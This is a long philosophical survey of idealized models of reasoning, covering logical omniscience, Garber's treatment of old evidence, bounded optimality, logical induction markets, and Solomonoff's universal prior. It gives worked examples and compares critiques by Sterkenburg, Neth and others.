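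The usual argument for coherence, that incoherent people can lose money whatever happens, proves too much when applied to logical facts. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Suppose you would pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if some digit of pi is odd. A bookmaker with a table of digits can sell you that bet only on digits that are even, so you lose every time. Your losses show that the bookmaker knows more than you do, which hardly makes you irrational.

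### Defences of the assumption

Robert Stalnaker's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) surveys possible justifications for assuming logical omniscience. The assumption might be a simplification, like ignoring friction, or a standard for thinkers to aim at. Or it might concern only implicit belief, so that someone counts as believing a theorem because it follows from the axioms they accept. This last defence makes the assumption true, but only of implicit belief. Implicit belief in a theorem is of little use to an engineer who can't derive it, and we would need the difference between implicit and explicit belief to explain the engineer's mistakes.

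Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, defends the assumption of logical omniscience as a simplification. On this view, epistemic logic describes knowers as a frictionless plane describes a slope, so it is unsuitable for some phenomena but entirely appropriate for others.

The assumption of instant deduction works in a simple version of a standard puzzle. Ann and Bea both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows that she is. Neither does. He asks again, and both say yes, because each realizes that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. The model is about what people learn from each other's silence, and assuming instant deduction does no harm when the deduction takes only a step or two. But with forty muddy children,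 the same model predicts that they will all say yes at the fortieth question, and we shouldn't expect real children to do that.

As a standard, logical omniscience fits Carr's view that the ideal is what one ought to believe with no mental limitations held fixed. Hintikka claimed, more modestly, that denying a consequence of one's own beliefs is "indefensible", because argument alone could force one to give up the denial. That is a fair criticism of a set of opinions, but it isn't always a criticism of the person who holds them. A mathematician who makes a reasonable conjecture that turns out to be false has an indefensible position in this sense but has done nothing wrong.

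The philosopher Gillian Russell argues in *How the Laws of Logic Lie* (2024) that logic itself idealizes. Ordinary first-order logic assumes, for instance, that every name refers to exactly one thing, which is false of names in English. Russell thinks logicians may use false laws when these are simpler or easier to work with. But Russell takes logic to be a science of truth, whose target is which conclusions follow from which premises. Whether a reasoner can find those conclusions is a separate question, and a good model of what follows from what may not help answer it.

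### When an assumption removes the task

The main objection to logical omniscience is that working out consequences is a large part of reasoning. It is most of what people do when they prove theorems, debug programs or plan routes. A logically omniscient agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it is a poor model for studying deduction. Similarly, a frictionless plane is a good model for studying how gravity moves a block, but a poor one for designing brakes, which work by friction.

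The removed-task test generalizes this comparison. One applies it by stating the target capacity as a task, giving the agent whatever the false assumption grants, and seeing how much of the task is left. If the task is to estimate a coin's bias from a hundred flips, nearly all of it is left under logical omniscience, because logic alone cannot reveal the bias. Nothing is left if the task is to prove a theorem or to decide how long to look for a proof. The model then has no variable that could represent doing the task well or badly, so the assumption cannot be defended on the grounds that it is only slightly false or that it makes the mathematics easier.

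Some logicians weaken the assumption of logical omniscience by adding "impossible worlds", where the truths of logic can fail, to Hintikka's models. According to Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, this makes it easy to model extremely poor reasoners, who can't perform even the most elementary deductions, but much harder to model anyone between them and the logically omniscient. If we say only that an agent knows whatever follows in one step from what it knows, then it also knows whatever follows in one step from that, and so on through every proof. The agent is therefore still logically omniscient, unless the model also counts steps.

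### Certainty without proof

Trying to get closer to the ideal can make a reasoner less accurate. The 10^100th binary digit of pi is either 0 or 1, and nobody can calculate it. A coherent reasoner must give the claim that it is 1 a credence of either 0 or 1. Suppose a reasoner tries to comply by picking one of these two credences for each of many such digits, and is right half the time. The squared error is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, so it averages 0.5. A reasoner who keeps a credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 every time.

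Being a better guesser doesn't change the advice much. If a reasoner's guesses are right with frequency a, extreme credences have an average squared error of 1 − a, which beats staying at 0.5 only when a is above 0.75. Giving each guess a credence of a is better still. The average error is then

a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a),

which is less than 1 − a for any a between 0 and 1. With a = 0.8, for example, it is 0.16 instead of 0.20. A reasoner who can't be right every time never gains accuracy on average by rounding up to certainty.

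So a reasoner can do worse by copying the ideal, but this depends on how closeness to the ideal is measured. The guesser resembles an omniscient agent in having only extreme credences. But the reasoner at 0.5 is closer on average when measured by squared distance from the omniscient agent's credences, because that distance is the squared error. Moving towards the correct extreme would help, but the reasoner doesn't know which one it is. Staffel's direct route to the nearest coherent credences has the same problem, because this question has only one coherent answer and finding it means calculating the digit.

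A defender of coherence can reply that a credence of 1 in a logical truth is more accurate than 0.5 in every possible situation. Sinan Dogramaci answers that being rational is different from being accurate, or even provably accurate. This seems right, because the proof that certainty would be more accurate doesn't help someone who doesn't know which claims to be certain of.

### Weaker rules for probability

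Ian Hacking proposed a direct repair in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). A possibility stays open for a person until they know it is impossible, and their credences need to be coherent only over open possibilities. Someone who hasn't tried to factor 2,047 may therefore be 50% confident that it is prime. Once they find that it equals 23 × 89, their confidence must drop to zero.

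Hacking's rule allows the sensible credence, but it also allows many silly ones. For example, it would allow a credence of 99.9% that 2,047 is prime until someone found the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rules until a proof appears leaves open what to believe before then.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal addressed what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explains a small drift in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the drift for over fifty years, and physicists still counted the explanation as strong support for the theory. Conditionalization can't reproduce this. If the credence in the evidence E is already 1, then for any theory T

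P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T),

so the evidence changes nothing. What Einstein discovered in 1915 was that the theory implied the drift, and an omniscient agent would have known that already.

Garber treated "T implies E" as a separate claim with its own credence. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a credence of 0.1, and thinks the theory is 90% likely to imply the drift if it is true and 30% likely if it is false. On learning that the theory does imply the drift, the physicist should raise the credence to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. The model now includes some of the reasoning it had left out, since discoveries in logic can change opinions. But Garber still required certainty about every truth that a truth table can establish. His agent needs to recognize fewer logical truths than a fully omniscient one, but Cherniak's 138 claims would still be too many for it to check.

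### The best program for a machine

Simon put the cost of thinking into the choice itself. His *satisficing* agent searches until it finds an option that meets a set aspiration level, then stops. Suppose someone is selling a house and receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from £100,000 to £200,000, and each week of waiting costs £2,000. If the seller's minimum is £x below the top price, the next offer beats it with probability x/100,000, by an average of x/2. Waiting another week is just worth the cost when

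x²/200,000 = 2,000,

which gives x = 20,000. The seller should take the first offer above £180,000. If waiting costs only £500 a week, the minimum rises to £190,000, and the average wait doubles from five weeks to ten. If waiting costs nothing, the seller should reject every offer below £200,000 and will never sell. Deciding when to stop is a real problem only if searching has a cost.

The example ignores the time and effort this calculation took. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined a "type II" rationality that maximizes expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that choosing the best deliberation is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than the original problem. They also object to settling for programs that would eventually find the right answer, since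 a chess program of that kind may take 10^50 times too long to choose its move.

Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, evaluates whole programs instead of single choices. Let L be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the value of what happens when M runs program l in an environment E. The boundedly optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), with l ranging over L.

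The machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best. This makes bounded optimality a standard the machine can meet. The best program may well rely on crude rules of thumb, and it needn't contain anything resembling expected utility maximization.

Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well as any other program once its machine is made faster by some constant factor. This allows some general constructions. Suppose a method gives better answers with more time but must be given its time limit in advance, and the deadline is unknown. One can run it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, keeping the latest answer. The worst case is a deadline just before a run finishes, such as just before 31 seconds, when the 16-second run is almost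 done and the last completed run took 8. The program has therefore always completed a run with at least about a quarter of the available time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the unknown deadline.

Computational limits can also reverse a conclusion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unlimited players repeat the game a fixed number of times, defection is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman's in which the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Using unlimited players to predict how limited ones will play this game can therefore give the wrong answer, so the idealized model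 fails the irrelevance test.

The weakness of bounded optimality is that it moves the hard problem from the agent to the designer, who has to find the best program. Knowing that such a program exists doesn't help much in finding it, just as a chess player can know that a perfect move exists without knowing which move it is.

A more popular defense of the ideal is that people only approximate it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij criticized this defense in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). A doctor, for example, may need to find the most probable combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms. With 30 possible diseases, there are over a billion combinations. Kwisthout and colleagues showed that for problems like this, several natural kinds of approximation are as intractable in general as the exact calculation, so the doctor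 may be unable to guarantee even a combination close to the best one. They recommended looking for restrictions that make the problem easy, such as few unknowns or simple connections between them. A theory of how doctors manage would then have to say which restrictions hold, rather than only that doctors approximate the ideal.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues ask what to believe before a proof arrives, a question Hacking left open. They model a reasoner's credences as market prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day n is a credence of 50% on that day. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. *Traders* are programs that place orders based on the prices. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such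 as n³.

A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each way of assigning true and false to sentences that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploit the market.

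Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on day 10. The trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day, so its total profit grows without limit and the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, it pays $5. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if it never proves either sentence individually.

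Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that computable prices can meet the criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines more of them every day into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, then at some price in between it does neither. Continuity also allows a stable price for the paradoxical sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", which would have none if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

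Many other properties follow from this criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, gives the reason informally: if the prices never came to reflect a pattern that some efficient method can find, a trader could use that method to exploit them. The price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are fully coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

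More usefully, prices can become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and its nth run takes 2^n days. By day 1,000 the prover has confirmed only nine runs. Yet from some day onwards, the market's price on day n for the claim that the nth run will output 0, 1 or 2 is close to $1. The separate prices for the three outputs also eventually add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which output is right. If efficient methods can't predict remote digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. For binary digits it approaches 50 cents, the credence with the lower squared error.

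Logical induction therefore restores much of what omniscience removed, since it allows intermediate credences in mathematical claims and provides grounds for criticizing some of them. However, almost all of its guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that meets the criterion will still meet it if the prices are changed on any finite number of days. They give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23, but the prices could equally be nonsense for the first 10^100 days. No finite record of prices could therefore show that a reasoner violates the criterion, so the criterion alone fails the prediction test. The algorithm they construct does produce definite prices each day, but it is far too slow to run.

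No one can work out in general how long to wait, either. Like the judge of computer programs, the market eventually gets every provable sentence right. But no computable rule can take any provable sentence and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, and give a day after which the sentence's price will stay above that level. The proof is much the same as for the judge, since such a rule would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is provable.

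*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical induction puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task will take. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm can't choose what to think about. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct the algorithm's effort there. Logical induction therefore leaves out the problem of allocating thought as much as logical omniscience did.

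No computable method can be both coherent in the limit and certain in the limit of every generalization whose instances are all true. A designer has to give up at least one of these three properties. The omniscient ideal has the last two but isn't computable, and it doesn't help a designer decide which to give up.

### Learning to choose without omniscience

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a similar theory for decisions. Suppose an agent can choose between a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi and a guaranteed payoff of 0.6. Under standard decision theory, it should calculate the digit and take the bet if the digit is 1. An agent that can't calculate the digit should surely take the 0.6.

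In some cases omniscience is contradictory as well as unrealistic. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A in this situation and 0 if it doesn't. An omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it will choose A, B pays 1 and it should choose B, but if it will choose B, B pays 0 and it should choose A. No deterministic agent can know all of this and also choose the better option, so the ideal doesn't exist here, like Norton's infinite sphere. Problems of this kind arise more naturally in games, where each player tries to predict the other.

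Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and each time it makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it repeatedly by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

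Suppose each decision is between a new remote digit of pi and a sure amount x, which varies. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises x, which it always delivers, so the agent can't keep estimating less than x. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, it earns about 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.49 either. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5, and since it may not overestimate, it has to earn that much. It can do so only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5.

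Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction to build a bounded agent. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the reward it predicted and keeps the actual reward, so hypotheses that predict too much run out of money. The agent still needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, and provably could not work with the same amount.

These results also concern only the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could give the best way to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. This is consistent with bounded optimality. Some program must be best for a given machine and a given range of problems, but its existence doesn't provide a general method for finding it.

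### What a limited observer can learn

An omniscient observer also sees different things in the same data. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation can't add information, since its result was implicit in the input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for observers with limited time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimizes

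(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The first term, called *epiplexity*, measures the structure the observer can find in the data. The second, *time-bounded entropy*, measures what remains unpredictable.

A pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from the classical measure. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, an omniscient observer finds only 256 bits of uncertainty. Assuming that good generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that for efficient observers the unpredictable part is nearly as long as the string, and the structure they can find is negligible. This supports the reasoner who stayed at 0.5, because treating a fixed digit as random may be the best description available to someone who can't compute it.

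The order of the data matters too. For an omniscient observer, a chess game contains the same total information whether the moves come before the final position or after it. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on records of games in both orders. The final position is easy to compute when the moves come first, but when the position came first, the models had to infer how the game had reached it. This order was harder to predict, but the models also learned more structure from it. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power, probably because they then learned only superficial patterns that both orders share.

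Another experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change at each step according to a simple rule. The models were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little structure to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. An observer with unlimited computing power would find all three trivial, because each rule is very short and the observer could run it.

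But running these rules doesn't require unlimited computation. Predicting rule 30 exactly takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a millisecond. Under the formal definition, even a modest time limit would leave nothing unpredictable. The experiment used neural networks because nobody can search every possible program, so its results describe what those networks could learn. A different kind of learner might have learned rule 30 easily with the same amount of computation.

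## The universal prior as an ideal of learning

A learner that tried every short program would have found rule 30 quickly, because the rule takes only a few bits to state. The universal prior extends this idea to programs of every length. Its supporters hope it can give learning a starting point that rules out no pattern in advance.

### A mixture of every computable hypothesis

Suppose the data arrive as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and a hypothesis is any rule that gives a probability for the next digit based on the digits so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a string x gives μ(x), the probability of the whole string. To combine many hypotheses, we give each a positive weight w(i), with the weights summing to at most 1, and add them up:

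ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

The mixture's probability that the next digit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 on the end.

For example, suppose a mixture gives weight 1/4 to the hypothesis "every digit is 0" and weight 3/4 to "the digits are flips of a fair coin." It starts with a 62.5% chance that the first digit is 0. After ten 0s, ξ(x) is 0.25 + 0.75/1,024, or about 0.2507, nearly all of it from the first hypothesis. The chance of another 0 has then risen to 99.9%.

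Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures mistakes by *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the digit that occurred. A predictor loses nothing if it gave that digit a probability of 100%, and one bit if it gave 50%. Since the probabilities given to successive digits multiply, their losses add, and the mixture's total loss on a string x is −log₂ ξ(x).

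The other terms in the sum can't be negative, so ξ(x) is always at least w(i)μᵢ(x). This is the *domination* property. It follows immediately that

(mixture's loss) − (loss of hypothesis i) = −log₂ [ξ(x)/μᵢ(x)] ≤ −log₂ w(i).

In the example, the first hypothesis has weight 1/4, so the mixture loses at most two bits in total on an endless run of 0s. The coin hypothesis loses ten bits on the first ten digits. The bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it.

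The universal version includes every hypothesis that a computer could calculate, and gives less weight to those that need longer programs. If a hypothesis has weight 2^−20, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than that hypothesis does, however many digits there are. If the hypothesis predicts every digit correctly and with certainty, the mixture gives the actual next digit a probability of 50% or less at most 20 times.

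But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. On another machine the same hypothesis might take 1,000 bits to state, and then the bound allows 1,000 bits of extra loss. Any universal machine can run an emulator of any other, so the two bounds can't differ by more than the length of an emulator. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of machine as changing the number of errors only by a constant. That constant hardly matters for an endless sequence, but it matters a great deal for a hospital with records of 300 patients, because always answering 50% would lose only 300 bits.

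### What no computable learner can do

In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. A predictor learns a sequence if the probability it gives to the correct next digit approaches 1.

The proof uses any given computable predictor to build a binary sequence one digit at a time. Each step runs the predictor on the digits so far and adds whichever digit it gives a probability of at most 50%, choosing 0 if there is a tie. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above 50%, so it never learns the sequence.

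Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the chance of a 1 as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n digits. A sequence defeats the rule if each digit is 1 when this estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first digit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the next digit is 1. That brings it back to 1/2, so the next digit is 0 again. The resulting sequence is 010101…, which a child could continue. A predictor that also checked for alternation would learn this sequence, but some more complicated one would defeat it.

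A mixture of all the computable hypotheses learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's theorem it can't be computable. Solomonoff noticed this in 1964. To compute the mixture, a program would have to list the hypotheses. But a hypothesis has to give an answer every time, and no program can list exactly the programs that always do.

### Solomonoff and Levin's way round

Solomonoff had another proposal, which Leonid Levin made precise around 1970. It admits every program, including those that get stuck and never print another digit. Listing all programs is easy, since a program is just a finite string of bits. The universal prior of a string x is then

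M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal here if no shorter opening part of it prints x. M(x) is also the chance that a machine prints something beginning with x when coin flips choose its program. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Rescaling them gives ordinary probabilities.

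Including the stuck programs lets a computer approximate M(x) from below. The computer runs every program for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight to the total when the program prints x. The total only rises, and M(x) is its limit. M also dominates every other quantity that a computer can approximate in this way. Putnam's construction doesn't exclude such an M, because the construction requires a definite answer at each step, and a rising estimate never provides one.

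*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate the prior, M(x), increasingly well. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and a ratio can rise or fall while both numbers rise. Suppose the search has found one six-bit program that continues x with a 1 and another that continues it with a 0. Each has weight 1/64, so the estimated chance of a 1 is 1/2. Then a slow five-bit program prints x followed by a 0, and the estimate falls to 1/4. Later a still slower four-bit program prints x followed by a 1, and the estimate rises to 5/8. We can't tell from the search so far whether a shorter, slower program is still to come.

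Sterkenburg proves that no cleverer method could avoid this. Suppose some method produced estimates of the chance of a 1 that only rose towards the correct value. A program could then print 1s until the estimate passed 50%, print a single 0, and repeat. The estimate would always pass 50% again, because the universal prior learns any endless run of 1s. The program would therefore print a computable sequence that surprises the universal prior infinitely often, which is impossible. So the universal prior's predictions are only *limit-computable*, meaning that a computer can produce estimates that converge on the right answer but can't determine how close they are.

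A forecaster who needs a number today has to stop the calculation at some point. As Sterkenburg points out, if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. If no computable rule decides, the forecaster isn't using a method a computer could follow. Giving every predictor a perfect way to tell which programs halt doesn't help, because the same proof also works for predictors with that ability.

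### Limits on length and time

The universal prior does well on the limit test for any single prediction. If we consider only programs up to N bits long and run each for at most T steps, the prediction approaches the ideal one as N and T grow. But the limit is singular for the ability to learn every computable sequence, because the universal prior has this ability and no predictor with finite N and T does, however large they are. In Norton's terms, these finite predictors approximate the universal prior's answers, but the universal prior is a second system with a property they all lack.

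A cut-off predictor also passes the relaxed form of the correction test. The proof of the loss bound requires only a list of hypotheses with positive weights, so it also works for a finite list. The predictor loses at most about K bits more than any K-bit program within the predictor's limits. This guarantee is useful and doesn't require anything uncomputable.

The universal prior requires a great deal of computing. There are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits, and about 4 × 10^90 of up to 300 bits. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) mentions two more practical relatives. The Speed Prior gives less weight to slow programs. Context Tree Weighting mixes only hypotheses that base each prediction on the last few digits, which makes an exact calculation fast. Both are easier to use because they give up some of the universal prior's generality.

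The false assumption of unlimited computing removes one part of learning, so whether it matters depends on which part one wants to study. The ideal learner still has to weigh hypotheses against evidence, because it starts out ignorant of the data and must change its mind as they arrive. But it doesn't have to think of the hypotheses, since it begins with all of them and knows what each one predicts. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a recent defence of the approach, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The design looks out of reach from 1960, but with infinite computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered it. Researchers published it in 2017, after decades of work on neural networks. A theory that assumes infinite computation explains why the transformer is a good predictor,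 but it can't explain why finding one was hard.

### Neth's dilemma

The choice of machine matters most when data are scarce. In the earlier example, with data 01010101, the ten-bit program that repeats 01 outweighed the thirty-bit program that switches to 1s by about a million to one. On a strange but still universal machine where the two lengths are reversed, the odds are about a million to one that the next digit is 1.

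In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and it is hard to explain why we should expect the next one to be green rather than blue. The universal prior favours "green" only if its machine has a shorter program for green than for grue, and the theory doesn't specify which machine to use.

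Its defenders reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Each universal prior dominates every other, so none rules out anything that another allows. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that when two probability distributions are related in this way, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event almost surely shrinks to zero as data accumulate. So on the irrelevance test, the choice of machine matters for the next prediction but almost surely not in the long run.

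The other familiar complaint is that the universal prior is uncomputable. Defenders reply that computers can approximate it. Neth accepts both replies for the sake of argument and shows that they don't work together. By Putnam's theorem, any computable distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two different approximations may rule out different sequences, and if they do, the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them.

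Predictor A always gives the next binary digit a 50% chance of being 0. Predictor B puts half its weight on a fair coin and half on an endless run of 0s. If only 0s appear, B's probability that the next twenty digits will be 0s is soon close to 1, while A's is still about one in a million. More data drive them further apart, as B's probability that every remaining digit is 0 approaches 1 and A's remains zero. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that whenever one predictor gives some probability to an event that the other gives probability zero, the first also gives some probability to this kind of polarization.

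Acceptable approximations to the universal prior would converge if they were all required to rule out the same sequences. But they would then share a substantive assumption about which patterns the world contains, and the universal prior was supposed to assume nothing about those patterns beyond computability. So its defenders can have either guaranteed convergence or a usable method, but not both.

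Neth considers the reply that approximations are just tools for reporting what one's real, uncomputable prior implies, much as someone who writes pi as 3.14 doesn't believe that pi is 3.14. Neth doubts that a person or machine could have an uncomputable prior, since it seems plausible that anything physical can represent and act on only a computable one. The comparison with pi also fails, because we can bound the error in 3.14 but not, in general, the error in an approximate prediction.

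The dilemma is a good reason to give up the claim that the universal prior is both free of assumptions and usable. It is less worrying for someone with a particular problem to solve. Two cut-off predictors that include a program for the actual sequence will both learn it, by the same loss bound, even if their machines are very different. But neither can guarantee in advance that it includes such a program. Subjective Bayesians such as Savage never expected this guarantee. Savage thought some disagreements between honest, careful people would last, and said this did not distress him.

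### What counts as an approximation

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be a "gold standard" for induction systems despite being incomputable. Sterkenburg compares this hope to Carr's defence of ideal epistemology, and grants that cut-off predictors do, in a clear sense, get better as their limits rise. But any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the universal prior under some choice of universal machine and limits.

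A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, whatever has happened, is a cut-off version of a universal prior. The prior comes from a machine that behaves like this forecaster when given any program beginning with 0. If a program begins with a thousand 1s, the machine runs the rest as ordinary code, and it prints nothing for all other programs. This machine is universal because it can run any ordinary program with a thousand 1s in front. But if we consider only programs of up to 1,000 bits, the forecaster is the only hypothesis that ever makes a prediction.

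The universal prior therefore fails the prediction test as a description of progress in machine learning, because someone could have described any methods researchers invented as a stage on the way to the ideal. Sterkenburg adds that some researchers may well have been trying to approximate the ideal, which is a question for historians.

The advice to approximate the universal prior has a related problem on the approach test. There are infinitely many universal priors, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. It also doesn't establish which approximations will predict better in the short run. And no computable approximation can learn all computable sequences, which was the ability that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

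A natural response is to fix the machine in advance. If everyone has to use a standard programming language, the stubborn forecaster is ruled out, and a preference for short programs gives real guidance. But the theorems can't justify choosing an ordinary language, because they hold equally for all universal machines. The justification presumably comes from experience that useful patterns tend to be short in the languages people write. Sterkenburg would call that an inductive bias, meaning an assumption that helps with some kinds of data and hurts with others. That seems right, though the bias is broad and rather successful, and someone who adopts it openly only has to stop calling the prior "universal".

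Sterkenburg is also sceptical that the universal prior justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The proof that the mixture learns every computable sequence uses domination, which holds for any positive weights. A mixture that gave a thousand-bit program more weight than a ten-bit one would also learn them all. Simplicity does affect how fast the mixture learns, since the bound is −log₂ w(i). With infinitely many hypotheses, any scheme must give large weights to only a few and let the rest shrink towards zero, but this doesn't determine which hypotheses should get the large weights.

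### Neural networks as evidence

Hutter and others who work with the universal prior are more optimistic. Hutter showed that when the universal prior predicts a computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. No comparable guarantee covers so many patterns at once, so people have understandably looked for ways to build something similar.

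In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues tried to train neural networks to perform universal prediction. They generated training data with universal Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that can run any program. They hoped that exposure to a very wide range of computable patterns would teach the networks a general prediction strategy, which the networks could then apply without searching through programs. The networks included transformers and an older design called the LSTM. They concluded that data of this kind are valuable and can teach networks universal prediction strategies.

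Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, observe that the transformers often did best of all the networks on sequences no longer than those in training, but often did worst on longer ones. This may be because the transformers used a fixed code for each position in a sequence and had not been trained on the codes for positions beyond 256. A different way of encoding position might have helped, so the failure isn't strong evidence against the whole approach.

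According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), an ideal learner given such data would keep a prior over possible universal priors and gradually work out which machine the data came from. The paper concedes Sterkenburg's earlier finding that no computable approximation has any of the ideal's optimality properties, and says its own ideal is also incomputable. It suggests only that studying this ideal may lead to better approximations.

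The most interesting evidence comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), a study of networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs can form 128 different lists, so there are 2^128 possible functions. A network that has seen the right output for half the lists still has 2^64 ways to complete the rest. Mingard and colleagues investigated why ordinary networks often complete the rest correctly.

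They first looked at untrained networks. A network with random parameters computes some function, and drawing the parameters repeatedly shows how often each function comes up. These frequencies are the network's prior. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's frequency roughly followed 2^(−K), where K is a measure of its complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the kind of method used to shrink zip files. The pattern hardly depended on how they drew the random parameters, but they could change the prior by altering the network itself.

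Mingard and colleagues then combined the prior with an estimate of how well functions fit the training data, and accurately predicted which functions networks would learn when trained by the standard method, stochastic gradient descent. They attribute the networks' success to structure in the data together with a bias toward simple functions. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and the bias is just strong enough to offset this growth. For instance, if there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and each has a prior of about 2^(−K), then each level of complexity gets about the same total prior. Without the bias, complicated functions would get almost all of the prior because there are so many more of them.

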